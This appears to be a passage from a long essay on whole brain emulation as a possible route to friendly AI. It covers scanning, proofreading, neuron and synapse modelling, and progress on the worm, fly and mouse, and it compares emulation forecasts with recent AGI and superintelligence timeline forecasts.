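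Expansion also lets researchers identify the proteins in a synapse, which may matter more than its advantage in price. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, and two synapses that look the same may have different receptors and affect the next neuron differently. In expanded tissue, technicians can attach coloured antibodies to particular proteins, and by staining repeatedly they have located about 20 proteins in one specimen. Each extra round takes more time and money. But if researchers scan a volunteer's brain and later discover that they ignored an important protein, they will have lost that person's brain for nothing, so they would want to practise the whole procedure on mice first.

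### From images to a wiring diagram

An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, and one tracing mistake can join it to the wrong neuron. Software does most of the tracing, and people then correct its errors. This proofreading has accounted for more than 95% of the cost of a project in electron microscopy. One team mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed during an epilepsy operation. Expert reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release had 104 finished cells out of some 16,000.

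At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

AI has already greatly reduced this work. Early tracers of the fly brain needed an average of 11.2 hours per neuron, and the later FlyWire project cut proofreading to 19 minutes. Mouse neurons are harder. A pyramidal neuron from the cortex, among the most difficult kinds, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at the wages of outsourced proofreaders. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint on PATHFINDER, an AI system that reportedly let proofreaders work 84 times as fast on good images. If that gain holds elsewhere, the 40 hours would fall to less than half an hour and the $400 to about $5.

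The same gain would reduce the human total to around 3.6 billion hours, which is still 1.8 million working years. Proofreading must therefore become perhaps another thousand times more efficient before a human scan is practical. There is some hope of achieving this, because the work is entirely digital and every human correction provides training data for the next AI system. The memo predicts that the problem will disappear once AGI exists, but that wouldn't help anyone trying to achieve emulation first.

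Another approach is to label each neuron so that software can recognise its fragments despite gaps in the tracing. The non-profit E11 Bio made mouse neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, like a barcode, and improved the accuracy of automatic tracing eightfold. But a virus has to carry the instructions for these proteins into the living brain, and one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the cells. Doing this to a human volunteer would also be much harder to justify than scanning a brain after death.

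Storage is less of an obstacle. Images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. But researchers have compressed brain images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing. That much compression would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

### How a neuron responds

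The part of functionalization that scientists understand best is what a neuron does in the next few milliseconds. One of the simplest models treats it as a leaky container of electric charge. If $u$ is the neuron's voltage and $I$ the current arriving from other neurons, then

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I, \qquad I = \sum_j w_j s_j(t).$$

The voltage drifts back towards its resting value $u_{\text{rest}}$ at a rate set by $\tau$, while incoming current pushes it up or down by an amount that depends on the resistance $R$. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The current is the sum of the signals $s_j$ from the connected neurons, each multiplied by the strength $w_j$ of its synapse. More detailed models, based on Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 work, track the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane and reproduce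 the shape of each impulse.

Researchers still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Treating the branches of a neuron as separate compartments may take about 100 times as much computing as treating the neuron as a point. It would also require more information from the scan.

A harder problem is finding the strengths $w_j$ of the connections. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but it doesn't directly give these strengths. Recording the brain's activity helps to narrow them down, though different sets of strengths can produce the same activity. To find out whether one neuron drives another, an experimenter has to stimulate the first and see whether the second responds. Optogenetics makes this possible by altering neurons genetically so that light switches them on or off.

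Randi and colleagues measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm, and the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted. Many neurons influenced one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. This is strong evidence that a perfect wiring diagram can be insufficient, at least in an animal that makes unusually heavy use of such chemicals.

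Researchers can hope to overcome this difficulty through measurement in small animals, but not in large ones. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and scattered light prevents microscopes from imaging deeper tissue. In humans, a probe inserted during surgery records about a hundred neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this level of detail will never be possible.

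Anyone emulating a human brain will have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, its connections and its molecules. Researchers plan to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can check the results, and then apply the method to larger brains, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### How a neuron changes

The equation above treats each synaptic strength as a fixed number, but in a living brain the strengths change constantly. Some rise or fall for a second or so after a burst of activity. Others change over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. An emulation that is to last needs a second rule,

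$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = f(\text{activity, chemistry, history}),$$

and scientists know the function $f$ only roughly. They have formulas that describe how synapses change under particular patterns of laboratory stimulation. Whether the same formulas hold for the irregular activity of ordinary life is unknown.

Most existing models leave out the rule by which synapses change strength, and keep the strengths at the values they had when the brain was scanned. Such a frozen model can respond to what it sees and hears, and may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But it can't form lasting memories, because those are largely changes in synapses. It retains new information only as long as the neural activity carrying it continues. A frozen copy of a mathematician could ask an intelligent question about a new theorem, but would soon forget the theorem. The copy would be almost useless for friendly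 AI research, which needs people who can build on their own work for years.

More or better scanning won't reveal the missing rule for how synapses change. Researchers would have to measure a synapse, wait a few hours or days and measure it again, but a scan at this resolution destroys the synapse the first time. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one doesn't solve the problem, because their brains were different to begin with. Even between worms of the same age and sex, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ. Scientists can observe living neurons in a dish repeatedly, but neurons in a dish are a poor model of a brain.

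One proposal, from the memo, is to build a very large set of measurements, each recording how a neuron of a certain type and starting state had changed a certain time after receiving certain inputs. Technicians would grow neurons, stimulate them, and take them apart at different times to see what had changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement. These figures are one person's guesses, made with an AI model's help, and they don't include the most important number, which is how many measurements would be enough.

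If the rules turn out to be much the same in everyone, the field will need to do most of this work only once, though each new brain will still need its own scan.

Wrong learning rules are one likely source of the subtle changes of character that would weaken the safety argument for emulation. Antidepressants, sleep loss and a small variation in a single gene all measurably affect how people feel, think or remember. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore match the person scanned at first but gradually develop a different character, as people sometimes do after years on a drug. Its builders could miss the problem even if they tested the emulation thoroughly in its first hour.

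### Running the result

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The largest graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI models) held 288 gigabytes each in 2025, so storing the brain's state would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of them. AI companies already run more than that in a single cluster. But the emulated neurons would also have to exchange signals constantly across all those chips, and the connections between chips are now a tighter limit than arithmetic speed.

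The amount of computation needed is unclear. The online summary gives about 10 exaFLOP/s for a human brain, or $10^{19}$ basic calculations per second. For a mouse brain, it gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, while the full text by Zanichelli and colleagues gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s. Scaling up this lower figure by the number of neurons gives about 0.12 exaFLOP/s for a human brain, some 80 times less than the summary's figure. This gap would greatly affect the cost of running an emulation, and it doesn't include the extra computation that learning would need.

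Computers have already simulated networks with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, and their network had fewer than a third of the synapses thought to exist in the outer layer of the brain alone. The experiment shows that computers are nearly powerful enough for emulation. However, the network wasn't a copy of any person's brain, and making it one would require the scan and the rules that nobody has.

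An emulation also needs a body, real or virtual. Without one, it would receive no sights or sounds and could not act. A human brain also relies on hormones and other signals from the rest of the body.

### The worm, forty years on

Experiments on animals show how these requirements fit together in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues reported the following position in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded at once |
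|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Parts of the brain only |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex | About 100 cells |

Even the worm, which ought to be the easy case, has not been fully emulated. White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of all its neurons and synapses, in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing by hand. In 2011, volunteers started OpenWorm to build the whole animal in software, and their virtual worm can crawl. The most advanced model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, fewer than half of the worm's total, and a body that feeds information back to them. It reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards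 food much as a real worm does, but unlike real worms, it can't learn.

Part of the explanation is that the 1986 map left out most of what a model needs. It was a composite of several worms and didn't show how strong the synapses were. Many worm neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of the impulses that standard models describe, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few neurons. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act at a distance over seconds or hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

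Optogenetics, one of the tools for gathering the missing data, was first used in the worm only in 2005. Recording the worm's neurons while it moves is difficult because its whole body bends and the neurons shift, and no large set of recordings yet covers 90% of them. Instead of modelling the biology, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, and reaching around two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

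The remaining reason is a lack of organisation. The data come from many laboratories in different formats, and no laboratory has all the skills needed. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to work out what each one does. They thought this would take thousands of hours of experiments.

Worm emulation may have failed so far because wiring diagrams are much less informative than people hoped, which would put the human project in serious trouble, or because nobody has made a properly funded attempt with modern tools. The lack of such an attempt explains a good deal, since thousands of hours of experiments is not much for a large institute. But Randi's measurements also support the first explanation. A faithful worm emulation would settle much of the argument at modest cost. Until somebody builds one, any schedule for human emulation assumes success at a step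 that has so far failed even in a worm.

### Fish, flies and mice

In larval zebrafish, which are almost transparent, researchers have made more progress recording neural activity than mapping the wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem and used the map to build a simple model, which correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. Liu and colleagues built a simulated fish, and then a robot, that used vision to hold its place in moving water. Another team recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and trained a network to predict the neurons' future activity. The team also planned to map that fish's wiring, which would give researchers both the structure and the activity of one vertebrate brain.

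The fly offers the best evidence so far that a connectome can predict behaviour. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fly brain using the leaky equation above. They took the connections from the FlyWire map and inferred whether each was excitatory or inhibitory from predictions of which chemical the neuron releases. The only number they adjusted was a single scale for the strength of every synapse, which they set so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% matched experimental results.

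The result is impressive because the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit the answers in advance. However, the tests mostly covered two circuits that biologists already knew well. In the model, neurons are silent until stimulated, synapses never change, and chemical signalling is reduced to excitation and inhibition. The 2025 survey praises the work, but Shiu co-wrote the survey and owns shares in Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation.

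Other groups have built detailed virtual bodies for flies. The one by Vaxenburg and colleagues walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but the artificial network that controls it was trained to copy real flies and has no connection to the fly's own wiring. Lifelike movement in a video of a virtual fly may therefore come mostly from the trained controller and the physics of the body, so a viewer can't tell how much of it a brain model produced. A better test would be to silence particular neurons in the model and see whether its behaviour changes as a real fly's does. In 2026 the memo's author still thought emulating a whole fly was out of reach.

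Work on mice has covered only parts of the brain. Billeh and colleagues modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and matched many of the responses that real mice show to moving patterns. The Blue Brain Project built 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, but had to guess which neurons were connected based on how close together they lay. Critics objected that a network with realistic statistics may still be wired differently from any real brain. In the best-mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, proofreaders have finished only about 2% of the neurons.

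The mouse is also the first animal on the list whose brain is too large to record in full, so emulating it will test whether researchers can infer what neurons do from how they look. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse programme to cost from $100 million to billions of dollars, and think a successful mouse emulation would probably be what triggers large investment in human emulation.

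## When do forecasters expect the first human emulation?

Published forecasts of $E$, the time until the first human emulation runs, centre on dates from the late 2040s to 2125. Forecasters disagree about the neuroscience, count different achievements as an emulation, and make different assumptions about who will pay for it.

### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

The easiest forecast to inspect is a computer model by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures, each calculated using random values for the model's uncertain inputs. This method, called Monte Carlo, shows how often each result occurs.

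In each future, the computer first randomly draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. The levels run from coarse models of neurons to individual molecules, and Sandberg centred the draw on detailed models of a neuron's electrical behaviour. This level determines $C$, the computing power needed to run one emulation in real time. The computer then draws a hardware budget $B$ between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely.

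The last hardware input is $M(t)$, the computing power that a dollar buys in year $t$. Sandberg took historical data on computing, drew random samples from it, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, so that growth is fast at first and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready in the first year when

$$B \cdot M(t) \ge C.$$

Scanning and neuroscience follow a separate clock. Serious work on both starts in a random year within three decades of 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, which Sandberg thought reasonable for an engineering project like the mapping of the human genome. Learning to turn a scan into a running model takes a much less predictable time, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

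$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

Suppose that in one future the hardware is ready in 2062, and work on scanning and neuroscience starts in 2030. Scanning takes nine years and is ready in 2039, while the neuroscience takes 25 and is ready in 2055. The emulation then arrives in 2062, when the hardware is ready, and faster neuroscience would not make it arrive sooner.

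In half of the modeled futures where emulation arrives at all, it arrives by 2064. It arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them, by 2080 in three quarters, and before 2040 in only 2.4%. The 2064 date comes from this model, although later writers sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

That median covers only the futures in which emulation arrives. In the other 20%, computing power levels off too soon. Including those futures moves the date by which half have succeeded to the early 2070s. Sandberg also ran the model on an older set of hardware data, which gave an earlier median of 2059 among the futures that reach emulation. But 51% of the futures in that run never do, so there is no year by which half of all futures have succeeded. He warned against treating either percentage as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

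### What moves the date most

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, so the date is most sensitive to the hardware curve. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, the median moved from 2064 to 2115. The exponential follows the slower average growth of the whole historical record, whereas the S-shaped curve reflects faster growth after 2000. Choosing between these two reasonable fits shifts the median by 51 years, almost twice the gap between the 2053 and 2080 quartiles.

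The date depends on both the level of detail required and the project's budget, because they determine how far computing power per dollar must rise before the project can run an emulation. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project with a billion dollars would have enough about 20 years before a project with a million. Needing molecular detail would make the date later, and Sandberg found that emulation would probably be infeasible if it had to represent all of a brain's proteins.

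Hardware now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2014. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short digest of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If fairly simple neuron models are good enough, the largest source of delay in Sandberg's model mostly disappears, and the date depends on the neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to estimate.

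Other changes would push the date back. Sandberg assumed that researchers would move from scanning small samples to industrial scanning of whole brains between 2014 and 2044. They hadn't clearly done so by 2026. If industrial scanning is equally likely to start in any of the remaining years, its average start date moves from 2029 to 2035. The model also has no limit on scanning costs and leaves out the price of energy. An emulation still counts as having arrived in futures where it would use more electricity than the whole world produced when Sandberg was writing.

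Sandberg said readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses. It is mainly useful for showing what follows from those guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

### Schons's dates and budgets

Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, expected in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. It would cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

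Schons called these figures optimistic and allowed for error only toward higher costs and later dates. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s, in the best case, to the late 2090s.

The schedule also requires the small animal, mouse and human emulations to each arrive on time. If each had an even chance of doing so once the previous one had, the chance of keeping to the whole schedule would be one in eight. Those odds are invented, but a delay at one stage would probably delay the later ones.

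Schons's budget for a human emulation depends on prices continuing to fall. He estimated that at current equipment costs, the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allowed for the entire emulation. The mouse emulation may also be late. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to map a mouse brain, and an emulation requires more than a map.

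In May 2026, an article from the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, also gave three to eight years for emulating the fly and the zebrafish, and a few decades for humans. It adds little independent support because it was about the same survey, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

### What neuroscientists and forecasters expect

Neuroscientists who don't work on emulation are much less hopeful. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in the autumn of 2024. Some study how the brain stores memories, and many more had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. For a worm, a mouse and a human, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated one. The median answers for a human were 2075, 2125 and 2200. The median 50% dates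 were 2045 for a worm and 2065 for a mouse.

The middle respondent therefore expected a worm emulation at about the time Schons hopes for a human one.

Some of that difference comes from the survey's strict definition. An emulation had to reproduce the original brain's causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Respondents also had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so their real median could be ten or fifteen years earlier or later than the reported 2125. Only about 8% of those invited replied, but the invitation described the survey as being about memory and didn't mention emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

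Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether emulation could work in theory. Respondents imagined a well-preserved brain, a complete map of its structure, and a large set of recordings from other members of the same species. They gave a median probability of 40% that this would be enough to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories, and 62% if researchers had recorded from that particular brain beforehand. Anyone emulating a human will probably lack complete recordings from that person, so the 40% figure is more relevant. It suggests that the typical neuroscientist seriously doubts the basic method as well as the schedule.

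The estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and combine predictions, is between those of Schons and the neuroscientists. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had 173 forecasters and a central date of November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. Few of the forecasters can expect to see the question settled, so they have little reason to keep their answers up to date.

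The 2073 date may also depend on AGI arriving first. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence at 1%. If the people answering the two questions think alike, nearly all of them expect the first emulation to be built after AGI exists, perhaps with its help. To assess the emulation route to friendly AI, we need the date at which people would build an emulation without that help.

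One small play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gave a probability of 38%. Because so little was at stake, this is hardly better evidence than a single person's opinion. A researcher who had published on emulation commented there that they used to be much more optimistic about achieving it before AGI.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is sometimes cited in this discussion, although it asked about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious chatbot as well as an emulation. The survey was conducted in early 2025 with 67 people, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2050.

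When Caviola and Saad asked which kind of digital mind would come first, respondents gave a median probability of 50% to a system built by machine learning and 15% to a simulation of a human or animal brain. These answers don't give a date for emulation, because someone who expected an emulation in 2045 would still put it second if they expected conscious AI in 2035. Caviola and Saad acknowledged that their sample probably overrepresented people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

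### What each forecast counts as an emulation

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | A convincing but generic human brain | Late 2040s, if all goes well | 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | A one-to-one model of a scanned brain, in real time | 2064, if ever | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Metaculus | A human brain "successfully emulated in full" | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
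| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy that behaves just like the original | 2125 | 2075 (10%) to 2200 (90%) |

Schons gives the earliest date in the table, but for the least demanding target, a generic emulation without any particular person's memories or personality. He expects the first emulations to be generic because no single brain will yield enough data, so researchers will combine data from many. He considers copying a whole identity a further, more speculative step, and gives no date for it.

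*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that drew on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, goes further, arguing that expert dates generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds with its synapses frozen. This fairly describes the survey's minimum standard, which doesn't require learning. It fits Schons's essay less well, because he says any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring due to activity. But he doesn't say how long his first human emulation would have to run, or whether it could learn a new subject.

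The difference between a generic brain and a particular person is crucial for friendly AI research because a brain assembled from many donors has no earlier life in which anyone could have judged its character. Its builders would have to run it to find out what it was like. The brain would also have to be able to learn. The value of $E$ that matters for the emulation route is therefore later than Schons's date, by an amount nobody has estimated.

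Small differences in wording can change forecasts a lot, even in a better-studied field such as AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and reported that asking about the same achievement in a different way can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. When surveys asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that outperform people at every task, the median was 69 years later. Differences of this kind could easily explain the 61 years between Sandberg's date and the neuroscientists'.

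### The record of earlier promises

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a conference that his team could build a human brain within ten years. Ten years later the project was still working on parts of rodent brains. Its model of rat cortex has about 1/20,000 as many neurons as a human brain.

Markram also helped found the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and received hundreds of millions of euros of public money. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims and management, and it moved away from simulating a whole human brain towards building shared research tools. A respondent to Caviola and Saad cited the project's failure to meet its goals as a reason to expect emulation only in the distant future.

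These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date from someone raising money for the work, but they are weaker evidence against emulation itself. Markram's team tried to build a large simulation before anyone had the wiring diagram or recordings to base it on, whereas Schons plans to collect the data first. He also attaches conditions and error bars that Markram's promise lacked. But Schons is arguing for a large new facility to do this work, and people who spend years on a technology tend to be the ones who expect it to arrive.

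Less committed forecasters have given widely different dates over the years. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 poll of 26 technology experts, whose median date for having the knowledge and computing power to build a machine functionally equivalent to the brain was 2085. Sandberg's central date in 2014 was 2064, and the neuroscientists' a decade later was 2125. The questions differed too much for these dates to form a trend, but the dates show no sign of converging.

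Forecasts of "a few decades" have lasted better than forecasts of any particular year. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) described recent proponents as expecting emulation in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute used almost the same words twelve years later. Twelve years is too short to prove the earlier proponents wrong. Sandberg also pointed out that if neuroscience is the bottleneck, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period with no progress visible to outsiders. That possibility is a reason to keep some probability on early dates, but it also makes the forecast hard to test before emulation arrives.

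Emulations of small animals offer a better test. On Schons's schedule, there should be a well-validated fly or zebrafish emulation by about 2034. If it arrives on time and can learn, his later dates will deserve more weight. If even the worm emulation is unfinished by then, the neuroscientists' dates will look more realistic. Until there are such results, it seems sensible to treat the late 2040s as an early possibility for a generic human emulation, and to put the central date in the 2070s or later for an emulation of a particular person that can learn.

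### How far money could bring the dates forward

All these dates depend on how much people will spend. Schons reports that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm mapped, whose wiring diagram appeared in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals such as flies. The cost has therefore halved roughly every five years. It would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to map a human brain for $1 billion, or to about a dollar to map one for $100 billion.

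At the historical rate, the cost falls a hundredfold in about 35 years, so a funder willing to spend $100 billion could have the map about 35 years before one willing to spend only $1 billion.

The calculation is crude, since human neurons are much harder to trace than those of a worm or a fly, and AI may already have made the trend out of date. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. Estimates for the mouse have changed even faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a full map of the mouse brain could take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Three years later, Schons thought it could be done in about five years for $100 million, though in the same essay he also put the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions.

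Current spending is far below these sums. The effort to record the activity and map the wiring of a single larval zebrafish's brain has cost over $10 million since 2019, and Schons wants about ten times that for the whole small-animal stage. The memo's author thought spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring human emulation meaningfully closer, but considered it unlikely before AGI. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought the prospects had worsened because earlier brain simulation projects had disappointed their funders and commercial AI now attracts the money.

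More money would do less to speed up the steps that must be done in order. A funder could order thousands of microscopes today, but nobody will know which proteins to stain in the human brain until somebody has a working mouse emulation.

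## Can either be finished before AI arrives by another route?

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters thought superintelligence could arrive within about a year. That spring, a panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI, a lesser achievement. Schons's most optimistic date for a first human emulation, the late 2040s, would be two decades too late if superintelligence arrived as soon as those forecasters thought possible, but roughly on time by the panel's estimate.

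### The shortest forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This means roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

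Their biggest reason was a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. For the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the researchers found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

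Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group then projected the new figures forward in several ways. The earliest result, February 2027, came from keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating how much more productive AI company staff say they have become. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

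Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached a similar view. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that November.

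### How much weight they can bear

Outsiders can't properly check METR's findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the research. He also pointed out METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

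Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much an AI helps them, and the tasks that AI does quickly may not be the ones delaying a project. Either way, forecasts based on self-reported productivity should assume a much smaller speedup than people report.

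The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One member's median date for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly. By November Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had fallen from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but if one report can move a date by three years, the next might move it back.

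Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks this approach overstates what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. The length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations implied. His evidence comes mostly from companies other than the one METR studied, so both findings could be true.

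The blogger thezvi took a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Unless someone tried to slow AI development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The longer forecasts

On Metaculus, the central forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. These forecasts predate METR's report, so they may have changed since. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 expert survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. The 2023 survey is now old enough that it is mostly useful as evidence of how fast expert opinion was already changing.

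The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, explains that the institute set a demanding standard. AGI must outdo professionals in the top 10% across non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047.

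Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls by 2050, the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by then is about 40%. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which in October predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The review grades its own predictions every year, and judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

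| Source | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Legg, late 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
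| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
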